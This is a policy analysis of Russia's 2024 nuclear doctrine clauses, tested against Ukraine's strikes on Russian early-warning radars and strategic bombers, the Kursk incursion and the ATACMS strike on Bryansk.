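Under paragraph 10, aggression by one member of a military coalition counts as aggression by all of it. Putin had not mentioned this in September. Krivolapov thinks Russia wanted to stop a single NATO country from sending troops to fight Russian forces and calling it a private initiative, a possibility that French President Emmanuel Macron had raised in public. Dmitry Stefanovich, another member of the panel, sums up the paragraph as "an attack by one means an attack by all", which mirrors NATO's own promise of mutual defence. Ukraine is not in NATO, so paragraph 10 does not make the alliance responsible for Ukrainian strikes.

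The joint-attack provision in paragraph 11 is the one that applies to Ukraine. It covers aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support" of a nuclear one. In 1995 Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state". Liang and Mutalov note that the new language closely follows this exception. The United States, Britain and France made similar pledges in 1995, and Grajewski thinks the similarity is deliberate, because it lets Russia answer criticism by pointing to Western policy.

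The 1995 exception had already removed the "nuclear immunity" of non-nuclear countries that attack Russia with a nuclear power's help, though Stefanovich attributes this change to paragraph 11. Paragraph 11 is new in treating the nuclear helper as a party to the attack. The link between the two states can also be looser than before, since "support" is a weaker word than "alliance". The decree does not specify whether "support" means weapons, intelligence, targeting data or money. *ATACMS, Storm Shadow and Nuclear Risk*, an analysis from Stanford University's CISAC, concludes that the provision implicates the United States and Britain in Ukrainian attacks on Russian territory.

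Calling an attack joint under paragraph 11 is a serious accusation, but it does not by itself lower the nuclear threshold. On the day Russia published the decree, Medvedev, the deputy chairman of the Security Council, claimed that it gave Russia a right to strike NATO facilities with weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 11 contains no such right. If Ukrainian drones burned down a Russian warehouse with the help of American satellite images, Russia could call it a joint attack by Ukraine and the United States, but some condition in paragraph 19 would still have to cover an attack on a warehouse.

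### The air-attack clause

The air-attack clause requires Russia to have reliable data on a "massive launch" of air and space weapons and on their crossing of its border.

Those two requirements make it stricter than 19(a), under which a single ballistic missile on its way to Russia or an ally is enough. The weapons must cross Russia's own border, so 19(e) would not cover a mass raid on Belarus or drones that saboteurs launch from inside Russia. But the weapons may be conventional, and the clause sets no requirement about the target or the damage. A large drone raid on a data centre would fit the wording of 19(e) more easily than that of any other condition, because nobody would have to show that the data centre was important.

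Much then depends on the word "massive". The Russian word, *massirovannyy*, is the ordinary military term for a massed strike and does not specify a number. Krivolapov writes that Russia's leaders will decide, according to circumstances, how many weapons are enough and which targets would justify a nuclear response. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy says some recent situations "could serve as such a pretext". Trenin, in the same panel, thinks a massed missile or drone attack would be enough, whatever the weapons' capabilities.

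PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024) reads the clause much more narrowly. It interprets "massive" in the context of Russia's long-standing planning for a major missile attack on its nuclear arsenal and leaders. Grajewski also connects the clause with Putin's long-held fear of a strike that would kill the leadership. Russia's behaviour supports these readings, since by November 2024 it had not responded to long-running Ukrainian drone attacks with nuclear weapons.

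The wording of 19(e) gives less support to a narrow reading. The drafters could have limited it to attacks on the nuclear forces or the leadership, as they limited 19(c) to sites that the nuclear response depends on, but they did not. Minic traces the language partly to the military doctrines of 2010 and 2014, which describe the massive use of precision weapons and drones as a general feature of modern war. The drafters may therefore have had a conventional air campaign in mind as well as a surprise attack on the Kremlin. They most likely wanted a clause wide enough to worry an opponent and relied on the president not to apply it literally.

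### What a critical threat could cover

The new conventional-aggression clause is narrower than the phrase "critical threat" suggests. It requires aggression with conventional weapons, so a cyberattack would not obviously qualify, although the critical-sites clause, which refers more broadly to "actions", might cover one. The aggression must also create the threat, so economic sanctions would not count even if they hurt Russia more than a bombing raid.

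The decree's only measure of severity is the word "critical", which it does not define. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation renders the same Russian adjective as "critical" in paragraph 18 and "grave" in 19(d), which differ slightly in meaning. Podvig told The Moscow Times (2024) that there was "no broad interpretation of what that means". He thought Russia had widened the range of scenarios in which it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons, but with "no automatic effect".

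In practice the president judges whether a threat is critical, since the decree does not require a court, the parliament or the General Staff to certify it. Russia also decides for itself what counts as its territory. Grajewski notes that the decree does not mention the four Ukrainian provinces that Russia annexed in 2022. Because Moscow claims them as its own, the clause, read literally, could apply to a successful Ukrainian offensive inside Ukraine. PISM points out that Ukraine had already used Western missiles in territory that Russia claims, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

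Territorial integrity was a late addition, at least in public. When Putin previewed the changes in September, he spoke of a critical threat "to our sovereignty" (Sputnik, 2024). The decree refers to a critical threat to sovereignty "and (or)" territorial integrity, so a threat to either is enough to meet the threshold.

The meaning of "sovereignty" matters more for data centres, since bombing one takes no land. According to Grajewski, Russian usage of the word is very broad, covering regime stability, freedom from foreign political interference, economic autonomy and control over the country's information space. On that view, Russia could present the loss of the computers behind its main search engine or largest bank as harm to its sovereignty, though the harm would still have to be critical.

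An older Russian usage is much narrower. Minic cites a 1998 text by the strategist Vladimir Dvorkin that lists an imminent threat of losing independence, sovereignty and territorial integrity among the situations "critical" to national security. If the 2024 drafters used the word in this sense, the threat must be of losing sovereignty altogether, which is not far from the end of the state. Krivolapov similarly thinks the new clause probably explains what Russia had meant by a threat to its existence.

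His reading works for sovereignty but not for territory, as Sokov's case of a forced return of Crimea showed. Grajewski reasons the same way about a Ukrainian seizure of Kursk. The threshold fell furthest for threats to territory. An invasion that threatened to take Moscow would meet both the old test and the new one. A single strike on an expensive building would meet neither on any ordinary reading, because Russia would still govern itself and keep its land. A months-long bombing campaign that stopped the government from functioning is harder to classify, but it fits the new wording more easily than the old.

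In one respect the clause is even looser than the 2000 doctrine, which allowed nuclear use only against large-scale aggression. The 2024 text requires the threat to be critical but sets no minimum size for the attack that causes it.

### Whether the threshold fell

Most analysts think Russia lowered its declared threshold. Kimball (2024) wrote for the Arms Control Association, in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, that the decree "appears to lower the threshold for nuclear use". PISM and Saradzhyan agree that Russia widened the conditions, as do several of the Russian specialists who defended the text. Kozyulin called the threshold "noticeably lowered", and Prokhor Tebin of Moscow's Higher School of Economics thought Russia had lowered it "in a very restrained and responsible manner". Krivolapov is the only member of the panel who treats the key phrase as an explanation of the old test,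 and the case of a lost province counts against his reading.

The Russian panel disagrees with Western critics mainly over the document's effect. Kozyulin argues that clearer red lines remove some uncertainty, and Krivolapov argues that opponents can infer from a detailed list that Russia will not use nuclear weapons in other cases. These arguments would be more convincing if the drafters had defined "critical", "massive" or "support". Tebin, moreover, praises the document partly because it stays ambiguous and makes an adversary's planning harder. Topychkanov's argument, which is about procedure, is better. Russia announced the main changes almost eight weeks before adopting them and then published the full text, so other governments did not have to guess at a secret revision. Stefanovich, the most cautious, doubts that a lower threshold does any good in itself but thinks the document might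 prove stabilising because it gives the nuclear powers an occasion to discuss their doctrines.

Grajewski thinks the text is mainly useful for manipulation. She argues that Putin would be unlikely to parse its clauses in a real crisis, and that its vague references to sovereignty serve to make Western governments fear that even modest steps could end in nuclear war. The Kremlin itself called the changes a "warning signal" to countries that might take part in an attack on Russia, according to Arab News' *Kremlin says changes in Russia's nuclear doctrine are intended as a warning* (2024). Both accounts are consistent with the view that the threshold fell, because a threat has to go further than the last one if the last one did not work. Grajewski herself writes that the new wording "significantly lowers" the threshold.

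It is unclear whether the warning worked. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024) suggests that the Kremlin hoped to make the United States doubt itself but might achieve the opposite. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian lieutenant general, told the newspaper Kommersant that Russia had lowered the threshold "quite significantly" but that the West would not believe it. The White House said it had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture, meaning the actual state of its forces. PISM saw no greater danger of nuclear use in Ukraine, because a nuclear strike would risk an American military response while Russia had the advantage on the battlefield.

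Saradzhyan raises the possibility that Russia's real threshold was already lower than its published one. Russian forces had rehearsed nuclear responses to threats against territorial integrity for years before 2024. In late 2022 Putin reportedly considered using nuclear weapons against a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and American intelligence put the chance of use at 50 percent, although neither the 2020 text nor the 2014 military doctrine provided for such use. If those reports are right, the 2024 text brought Russia's published policy closer to its practice, and an attack that meets none of the published conditions could still draw a nuclear response.

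When Putin signed the new decree, Russia had two public thresholds for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The 2014 military doctrine still required a threat to the state's existence, a stricter test than the one in the new Basic Principles. Saradzhyan notes that, according to Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, the doctrine legally ranks above the Basic Principles.

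## Ukrainian strikes on Russia's warning radars and strategic bombers, 2024–2025

Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. In May 2024 its drones damaged one early-warning radar station and apparently tried to damage another, and in June 2025 they destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. No other known attacks have come as close to meeting the conditions of the critical-sites clause, which had the same Russian wording on both dates. Russia did not respond to any of these attacks with nuclear weapons, and there is more than one plausible reason why.

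### The warning radars at Armavir and Orsk

The station near Armavir, in south-western Russia, has two large Voronezh-DM radars. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, explains that the station replaced Soviet-built radars in Ukraine, whose data Russia stopped taking in 2008 because it considered them unreliable. The Armavir radars have a range of about 6,000 kilometres, and RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, lists the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf among the areas they cover. The Orsk station is near the border with Kazakhstan, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Its single Voronezh-M radar has faced south, covering the Middle East and western China, since December 2016.

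Drones reached the early-warning radar sites at Armavir on 22 or 23 May 2024 and Orsk on 26 May. A satellite image of Armavir from 23 May showed debris around one of the two radar buildings, and photographs from the ground showed severe damage to both, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024). Radar faces are fragile, so even limited damage can disable a radar for a long time. At Orsk, satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

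It is not known how long the Armavir station was out of action. *Early warning* lists both of its radars as operational in 2026, but as late as August that year outside specialists still did not know whether they had resumed work.

Ukraine's reasons matter because attacking radars that help Russia fight in Ukraine looks different from attacking Russia's ability to detect American missiles. A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that both stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. This is partly true of Armavir. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, calculated that it could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, but drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Podvig was more doubtful. In a post quoted in Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’* (2024),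 he pointed out that at the distance of Crimea the western radar cannot detect anything below an altitude of about 20 kilometres, and that it might not be connected to the air defences there.

The explanation fails for Orsk, since the radar is too far away and faces the wrong direction. An American official told The Washington Post that neither site had supported Russia's war in Ukraine. Acton suggests in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) that the Armavir strike might have been preparation for firing ATACMS, an American ballistic missile, at Crimea, but he notes that these missiles had been getting through without much trouble while the radar was working.

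### How much warning Russia lost

Acton thought the strikes "probably didn't undermine" the performance of the warning system "all that much", because it has some redundancy. But in Responsible Statecraft, Theodore Postol, an American physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, called the radars the "singular foundation" of Russia's strategic warning and thought tampering with them carried "very grave risks" of a mistaken launch.

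Postol is right that Russia depends heavily on radars. It has few warning satellites, and for a time in the 2010s it had none that worked. But Armavir is only one station in the radar network, and other stations watch the most dangerous directions. American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, and American missile submarines mostly patrol the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia also had some backup in the south. Its satellites can detect the heat of a launch there, and the Moscow missile defence system's Don-2N radar also provides early warning, although it would detect missiles later than Armavir would.

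The loss would have mattered most if a nuclear power had fired missiles from the Mediterranean or the Middle East while the radars were down. Russian officers might then have received a satellite warning that the nearest radar could not confirm. The War Zone also points out that less overlap between radars makes a false alarm harder to recognise.

Acton's main concern is that if Russia doubts its warning system, it may launch on a false or misread signal for fear of losing its missiles on the ground. This risk has little to do with the critical-sites clause. The published basis for such a launch would be condition 19(a), reliable data on a ballistic missile attack, but the data would be wrong. Damage to a radar can therefore make nuclear use more likely even if nobody in Moscow thinks the damage itself justifies it.

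### Whether the radar strikes met the condition

The War Zone wrote that the Armavir strike could meet the published condition. Acton went further, writing that Russian doctrine allows a nuclear reply to conventional strikes on the systems that direct its nuclear forces, and that this was "exactly the circumstance that has come to pass". Both relied on looser versions of the clause, as The War Zone quoted the English translation, which uses "undermine", and Acton left out the requirement about the nuclear response.

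Under the Russian wording, a site qualifies only if its loss would make the nuclear forces' response fail. Armavir was a military site and almost certainly a "critically important" one, but without it Russia could still have detected an attack from most directions, passed orders and fired back. The argument for including it depends on a launch from the Mediterranean, and even then Russia would have had satellite data and the option of retaliating after the warheads landed.

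Orsk is an even weaker case. It covers part of China, a nuclear power, but so do stations farther east. The lack of damage there does not rule out that the condition was met, because the clause is worded so that the importance of the site matters, not the success of the attack. Anyone arguing that the condition had been met would need to show that the attacks formed a campaign against the whole network. Two attacks in four days could look like the start of one, and Acton thought Russia might fear this because Ukraine had just shown that it regarded such radars as legitimate targets.

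### What Russian officials said about the radars

The Kremlin said very little about the attack. On 29 May a reporter asked its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether it had damaged nuclear parity with the United States. He called the question "specific" and referred it to the defence ministry, according to Gazeta.ru. Viktor Bondarev, a senator and former commander of the air and space forces, had said that Russia had weapons, including nuclear ones, to repel any attack.

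Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister who is now a senator, was the first official figure to acknowledge the drone strikes, in a post on 25 May. He speculated that the United States had known about them or even directed them. Acton was certain that it had not, but thought Russian leaders would at least wonder, because they believe Washington directs Ukraine's targeting.

On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" to the drone strikes and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent them. He separately warned the United States of "fatal consequences" that day, but according to Reuters' *Russia warns US against 'fatal' miscalculation in Ukraine* (2024), that warning concerned American permission for Ukraine to fire American weapons into Russia. The nuclear exercises that Russia began in its Southern Military District on 21 May were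 not a reply to the Armavir strike, because Russia had announced them earlier that month and started them before the drones arrived.

The Washington Post reported on 29 May that American officials had formally expressed concern to Kyiv about the strikes. One official was concerned that damage to the radars could harm strategic stability between Washington and Moscow. Podvig later said that the United States had "probably hinted to Ukraine that they need to be careful with certain targets".

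### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine, the country's domestic intelligence agency, launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine named four targets: Olenya in the Arctic north, Belaya in Siberia, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in central Russia. A truck bound for a fifth base, Ukrainka in the far east, reportedly caught fire on the way. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the preparations had taken 18 months.

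Ukraine had attacked the bombers before. Starchak (2025) writes in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that Ukrainian drones damaged at least two at the Engels base in 2022 and hit a cruise missile store there in March 2025. Russia had moved aircraft away from Engels because of such attacks, but only four airfields were suitable as permanent bases for its heaviest bombers, and some of the aircraft went to Olenya and Belaya.

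Ukraine first claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Independent counts are much lower, and they differ partly because they count different things. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, drew its figures from imagery and foreign officials, while The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* separated what satellites confirmed from what the drones' cameras recorded. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, counted only heavy bomber losses. The defence publisher Janes made another independent count, which the analyst Fabian Hoffmann quotes in his Missile Matters article *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*

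| Count | Aircraft | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian claim | 41 | Damaged or destroyed, all types |
| Janes, quoted by Missile Matters | At least 22 | Heavily damaged or destroyed |
| The Insider, drone footage | Up to 23 | Aircraft hit |
| The Insider, satellite images | 15 | Destroyed |
| Liang | 12 | Destroyed: seven Tu-95MS, four Tu-22M3, one An-12 transport |
| American officials, quoted by Liang | Around 10 | Destroyed |
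| Kristensen and colleagues | 8 | Seven Tu-95s destroyed, one damaged |

The destruction of seven Tu-95MS bombers matters most for nuclear policy. These heavy bombers can launch nuclear cruise missiles at the United States, and New START, the arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, counted them as strategic weapons. The Tu-22M3 has a shorter range and fell outside the treaty. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked Russia's other heavy bomber, the Tu-160, but Liang found no evidence that it destroyed any.

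The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) describes an image of Olenya from 4 June. Crews had already removed the remains of one of three confirmed Tu-95MS bombers, and burn marks pointed to five lost aircraft in all. The count of seven has held up, however, and Kristensen and colleagues still used it almost a year later.

The seven aircraft lost were about 13 percent of the 52 Tu-95MS bombers that the Federation of American Scientists had estimated were in service. Starchak's ranges for the whole heavy bomber force total 60 to 73 aircraft, so the loss was about a tenth. He also cites a Financial Times figure of 20 percent, which includes damaged aircraft and counts only those that were ready to fly. Hoffmann's 18 percent assumes the loss of about 20 strategic bombers, more than the imagery supports. The percentages don't reflect the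 condition of the aircraft, which Hoffmann notes were in working order, some already fuelled, or the time needed to replace them. Starchak estimates that this would take at least seven years, because Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year.

### What the bomber losses did to Russia's nuclear response

Bombers account for the smallest share of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the 2026 total at about 1,796, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 in storage at bomber bases. They think the 200 may be at Engels and Ukrainka, which the drones did not hit. Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. If the tenth of the bombers that the raid destroyed would have carried a tenth of those warheads, Russia lost the aircraft to deliver about 20 warheads, or slightly more than 1 percent of the deployed total.

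Even this may exaggerate the effect on Russia's ability to retaliate. Bombers parked in the open would be among the first targets destroyed in an American strike, and any that escaped would need hours to reach their own targets. Hoffmann therefore doubts that Russia expects its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war, and thinks it relies on submarines and mobile missiles to strike back. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), Podvig says that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in a retaliatory strike and are mainly useful for demonstrating power and readiness to act.

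The critical-sites clause therefore does not fit Spiderweb. The air bases were important military sites, but losing them would not make the nuclear response fail. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, reports a Ukrainian assessment that the damaged aircraft included some used for nuclear command and control, which could suggest that the clause does apply. The Ukrainians may have meant the A-50, since Starchak lists at least one among the losses. The A-50 is a flying radar that tracks aircraft and directs fighters, a different job from relaying launch orders to missiles and submarines.

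The raid fits the other conditions for nuclear use no better. Podvig rejected the idea that Russia could use it to justify a nuclear strike, since it threatened neither Russia's sovereignty nor its territorial integrity. The Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center's *The Kremlin’s Nuclear Rhetoric Failed* quotes the air-attack clause in describing what Ukraine defied, but that clause requires the drones to cross the Russian border, and these took off from inside Russia. The joint-attack provision would need evidence that a nuclear state supported the raid. Podvig thought the operation had probably not required American intelligence, because "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there.

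Hoffmann contrasts the raid with an attack on a missile submarine in dock. Russia had 13 such submarines in 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that one from each of the two classes is usually under repair. Each can carry 16 missiles with several warheads apiece, or several times the 20 warheads in the bomber estimate. Russia could still retaliate after losing one, and the clause would probably still not apply, but the loss would be much harder for Moscow to dismiss.

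### How Russia answered

The Russian defence ministry said that its air defences had repelled the attacks in three regions and acknowledged damage to aircraft in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Peskov first commented on 3 June. NV's *Kremlin comments for first time on strikes targeting Russian strategic aviation* (2025) reports that he said Putin had received information "in real time", that the Investigative Committee, Russia's main criminal investigation agency, had opened a case, and that the public should wait for the results. These remarks did not refer to the Basic Principles.

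Russia continued its conventional air attacks on Ukraine, including a drone strike on Kharkiv on 7 June. That day Reuters quoted American officials as saying that the real retaliation for Operation Spiderweb was still to come and would be "vicious and unrelenting", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025). It is therefore hard to say which later air raids would have happened anyway.

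Russia more clearly changed where it keeps its bombers. Satellite images since the raid show most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, close to the Chinese border and far from Ukraine, with only one or two at each of the other bases. Russia also stopped sending Tu-160s to Belaya and scattered them. It reportedly put up anti-drone nets at its missile submarine base in Kamchatka during 2025. The survey by Kristensen and colleagues, which runs to the spring of 2026, records no attack on heavy bombers after Spiderweb.

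### The secret planning papers of 2008–2014

Russia's published conditions for nuclear use contain no numbers, but some of its internal papers do. In February 2024 the Financial Times described 29 secret Russian military files from 2008 to 2014, which Western sources had shown it. The Irish Times also published the article, as *Russians rehearsed using tactical nuclear weapons at early stage of conflict* (2024). Experts who reviewed the files considered them genuine. The Kremlin did not respond to a request for comment.

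The files include war games and training presentations for naval officers. They concern tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind intended for use on or near a battlefield. In one exercise Russia faces an invasion by China and may use such weapons if the enemy sends in a second wave of troops. A presentation for naval officers gives broader criteria, among them an enemy landing on Russian territory, the defeat of the units that guard the border, and an imminent conventional attack. The article also lists these possible conditions:

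- the loss of 20 percent of Russia's ballistic missile submarines
- the loss of 30 percent of its nuclear-powered attack submarines
- the loss of three or more cruisers
- the loss of three airfields
- a simultaneous hit on the main and reserve coastal command centres

Russia's losses by the end of 2025 were well short of the numerical triggers. The 20 percent trigger for missile submarines meant the loss of three of Russia's 13, and Ukraine had sunk none. It had also sunk no nuclear-powered attack submarines and only one cruiser, the *Moskva*, in 2022. Spiderweb was aimed at four or five air bases, but the confirmed losses were at two. The drones destroyed aircraft there, but both airfields were still in use afterwards.

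The article reports no trigger for bomber losses. The 20 percent trigger in the files applies to missile submarines, which carry more than three times as many deployed warheads as the bombers and are much more likely to survive a first strike. The Financial Times estimated in June 2025 that the drones had destroyed or damaged 20 percent of the long-range aircraft ready to fly, but the match with the submarine figure is a coincidence and does not mean that the trigger was met.

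Even a close match would have been weak evidence that Russia had reached its nuclear threshold, because the slides define the threshold as a combination of factors in which Russia's losses "would irrevocably lead to their failure to stop major enemy aggression". Losing the listed number of ships or airfields is a sign that the navy is losing a large war, but not if the losses are spread over several years and inflicted by a country without a real navy. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the newspaper that the files are meant to train units to keep the nuclear option available to politicians, not to set rules for using it. William Alberque of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who once worked on arms control for NATO, thought that Russia was still behaving in line with the ideas in the files. But he expected the threshold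 to be higher against Ukraine than against China or the United States, because Ukraine cannot invade on the same scale and a nuclear strike on it could bring the Americans or British into the war.

The files are also old. Some date from before February 2010, when the looser doctrine of 2000 was still in force, and their phrase about a "critical situation for the state security of Russia" closely resembles that doctrine's wording. Others come from years when the published threshold was a threat to the state's existence. Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, thought the files showed that the operational threshold was "pretty low". If he is right, they support Saradzhyan's suspicion that Russia's real threshold was lower than its published one.

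The criteria without numbers more closely match later events. Ukrainian troops defeated border units and held Russian territory in the Kursk region from August 2024, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The reported triggers concern ships, bases, command centres and territory, not civilian buildings or economic targets.

### What Russia's restraint can and cannot show

The simplest explanation for Russia's restraint is that neither attack met a condition for nuclear use. This fits the strict Russian wording of those conditions and what Podvig, Hoffmann and Starchak say about the small effect of the bomber losses.

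It is also possible that Russian leaders thought the critical-sites clause did apply, at least to Armavir, and decided against nuclear use. That would have been consistent with paragraph 19, which allows the president to use nuclear weapons but does not require it. He had good reasons to hold back, because a nuclear strike would have been vastly disproportionate to a damaged radar and might have brought the United States into the war.

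Others think the threat was never literal. Acton advised taking it "seriously rather than literally", meaning that a Russia worried about its command system would be more likely to issue threats or raise its forces' alert level than to fire. The Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center goes further, treating Spiderweb as proof that the Kremlin's rhetoric had failed. Foreign Affairs describes the raid as a defeat for nuclear deterrence, because Moscow's long-standing warning that a conventional attack on its strategic weapons could bring a nuclear response did not stop Kyiv.

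That last argument shows only that the threat did not deter the raid. Russia might still carry out the threat in other circumstances. The threat may also have had some effect. Podvig noticed that Ukraine seemed to have limited itself to bombers that were taking part in attacks on its territory, and had apparently left the Tu-160s alone. This might have been caution about nuclear thresholds, perhaps with American encouragement. He also allowed that Ukraine might have tried to hit other bases and failed, as the burnt-out truck near Ukrainka suggests.

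All of these explanations predict the same outcome, so the outcome is not evidence for one over another. It is also weak evidence about small risks. If each of the two attacks had carried an alarming one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear response, Russia would still have held back after both about nine times in ten. Acton similarly warned that "an uneventful outcome should not obscure the potential dangers".

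Sokov read the published list as conditions under which nuclear use is almost certain, and many press summaries treated the critical-sites clause as covering any critical military site. If both readings were right, Russia would almost certainly have used nuclear weapons after Armavir. It did not, so at least one reading is wrong. The Russian wording is reason enough to reject the broad reading of the clause, whether or not Sokov is right.

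When Russia replaced the Basic Principles in November 2024, six months after the radar strikes, it widened several conditions for nuclear use but did not change the one on attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. If officials had thought the Armavir strike exposed a gap in that clause, they could have named warning radars or dropped the requirement about disruption. They did neither, so the loss of a radar is not in itself a published ground for nuclear use. They may have thought the clause already covered any attack serious enough to worry about, or they may have preferred to keep its limits unclear.

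Starchak draws the broadest conclusion, arguing that because Russia uses its bombers as conventional weapons in Ukraine, attacking them in practice no longer risks nuclear retaliation. He says Spiderweb showed that such attacks "within a local conventional conflict" will not provoke it. "Will not" is too strong for a single case, but his restriction to local conventional conflicts is important. He thinks Russian nuclear doctrine has always been aimed at the United States. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to exploit a blind spot in Russia's warning system, while an American strike on the same radar could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and Russian officers would have only minutes to decide whether it was one.

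## The Kursk incursion and Western missiles fired into Russia, 2024

Ukraine's ground invasion of Kursk was the closest test of the conventional-aggression clause. About 11,000 Ukrainian soldiers crossed into the Russian region on 6 August 2024, and Ukraine held land there for more than eight months. Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv denies Russia's claim of Kursk Oblast recapture* (2025) calls this the first large-scale invasion of Russian territory by foreign forces since the Second World War. In November, on the day Putin signed the new Basic Principles, Ukraine fired American ballistic missiles into the neighbouring Bryansk region. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to either attack, and analysts still disagree about what that proves.

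### What Ukraine held

Small Ukrainian units broke through thin border defences and took the town of Sudzha, nine kilometres inside Russia. Some may have advanced as far as 35 kilometres, according to *Ukraine's Kursk Incursion* (Evans, 2025), an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War.

Estimates of the area Ukraine held at the incursion's peak range from 900 to about 1,250 square kilometres, or at most about 4 percent of Kursk region. Army Technology's *Russia claims defeat of Ukraine forces in Kursk* gives the lowest figure. Evans put Russian gains by 5 February 2025 at roughly 655 square kilometres, or 57 percent of what Ukraine had taken, which implies a peak of about 1,150. Two weeks later, Sergei Rudskoi, first deputy head of the Russian General Staff, claimed that Russia had recovered more than 800 square kilometres, or 64 percent, which implies a peak of about 1,250 (The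 Moscow Times, *Russia Claims to Have Retaken 64% of Kursk Territory*, 2025).

Putin wanted the land back by mid-October 2024, then by January 2025, but Russian forces missed both deadlines. Ukraine still held 428 square kilometres on 6 February, according to Faulconbridge of Reuters, and lost more than 300 of them in March. On 26 April Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told Putin that Russian troops had retaken the last village. Kyiv denied this, and a Ukrainian monitoring service had shown Ukrainian positions in two border villages the day before.

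Russian officials described the incursion in mild terms. Putin announced an "anti-terrorist" operation and did not step up his nuclear threats (Allison, 2025, *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*). In April 2025 he dismissed the incursion as an "adventure" that had "completely failed" (The Moscow Times, 2025, *Russian Army Says Kursk Region 'Fully Liberated' From Ukraine*). The Basic Principles use the word "aggression", and if Putin had applied it to Kursk, he would have faced questions about how he planned to respond.

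### Existence of the state, or territorial integrity

In August 2024 the 2020 text still applied, so only a threat to the existence of the state would have met the clause, and the incursion did not come close to posing one. Evans judged that Russia could certainly expel the Ukrainians whenever it committed enough troops, but that Putin kept giving priority to his advance in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. If Putin had thought the state might fall, he would have put Kursk first. Ukrainian officials described the operation as a way to pin down Russian forces and did not claim to want the land permanently.

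The 2024 test, a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, is harder to apply. Ukraine plainly violated Russia's territorial integrity when its army occupied a town and set up a military administration there. Its troops also had Western armour, artillery and air defence systems, so Moscow could have invoked the joint-attack provision and blamed the suppliers too. But nothing made the threat critical. The area was small and far from any major city, and Putin's priorities suggest that he could tolerate its loss for a while.

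Ukraine still held part of Kursk region when the new text took effect, so for about five months the looser clause was in force while a foreign army occupied undisputed Russian land. Russia responded by building up a force of about 78,000 troops, 11,000 of them North Korean. Losing a little territory did not lead Russia to use nuclear weapons under either version of the text. But by November Russia was slowly winning in Kursk, and a shrinking threat is easier to tolerate. Putin might have seen the same clause differently if Ukrainian forces had been advancing on the city of Kursk.

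Gerasimov's announcement also bears on which territory counts as Russian. In *Russia pushes Ukrainian forces out of Russian territory*, Wilk and Żochowski (2025) find it paradoxical that Russia declared the enemy driven out of the Russian Federation while Ukraine still held parts of the four provinces that Russia annexed in 2022. They conclude that Moscow does not yet treat those provinces as Russian in practice. A victory announcement is weak evidence of a legal position, and Russia has not withdrawn its formal claim to the provinces. Still, their reading is consistent with the lack of a Russian nuclear response to attacks with Western missiles there.

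### Six missiles at Bryansk

On 12 September 2024 Putin warned that if NATO countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, they would be "at war with Russia". Two months later President Joe Biden gave limited permission. Allison connects his decision with the arrival of thousands of North Korean troops to fight on Russia's side. A commentary from IAI, an Italian research institute, says the permission covered only Kursk region, while PISM says it covered strikes on the Russian and North Korean forces fighting there.

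The first known strike landed in Bryansk region, next to Kursk, on 19 November. Russia's defence ministry said that Ukraine had fired six ATACMS missiles, that air defences had shot down five, and that debris from the sixth had started a fire at a military site. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Peskov said the same day that the new doctrine allowed a nuclear response if Ukraine used Western non-nuclear missiles against Russia.

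PISM rejects this, arguing that the strike only seemed to cross one of the published thresholds. It thinks the launch conditions are meant for a major attack on the nuclear arsenal or the leadership, whereas Ukraine had a limited number of short-range missiles and used them selectively. This argument is convincing for the air-attack clause, which requires a "massive" launch, but less so for condition 19(a), because ATACMS is a ballistic missile and a single ballistic missile on its way to Russia is enough to meet that condition.

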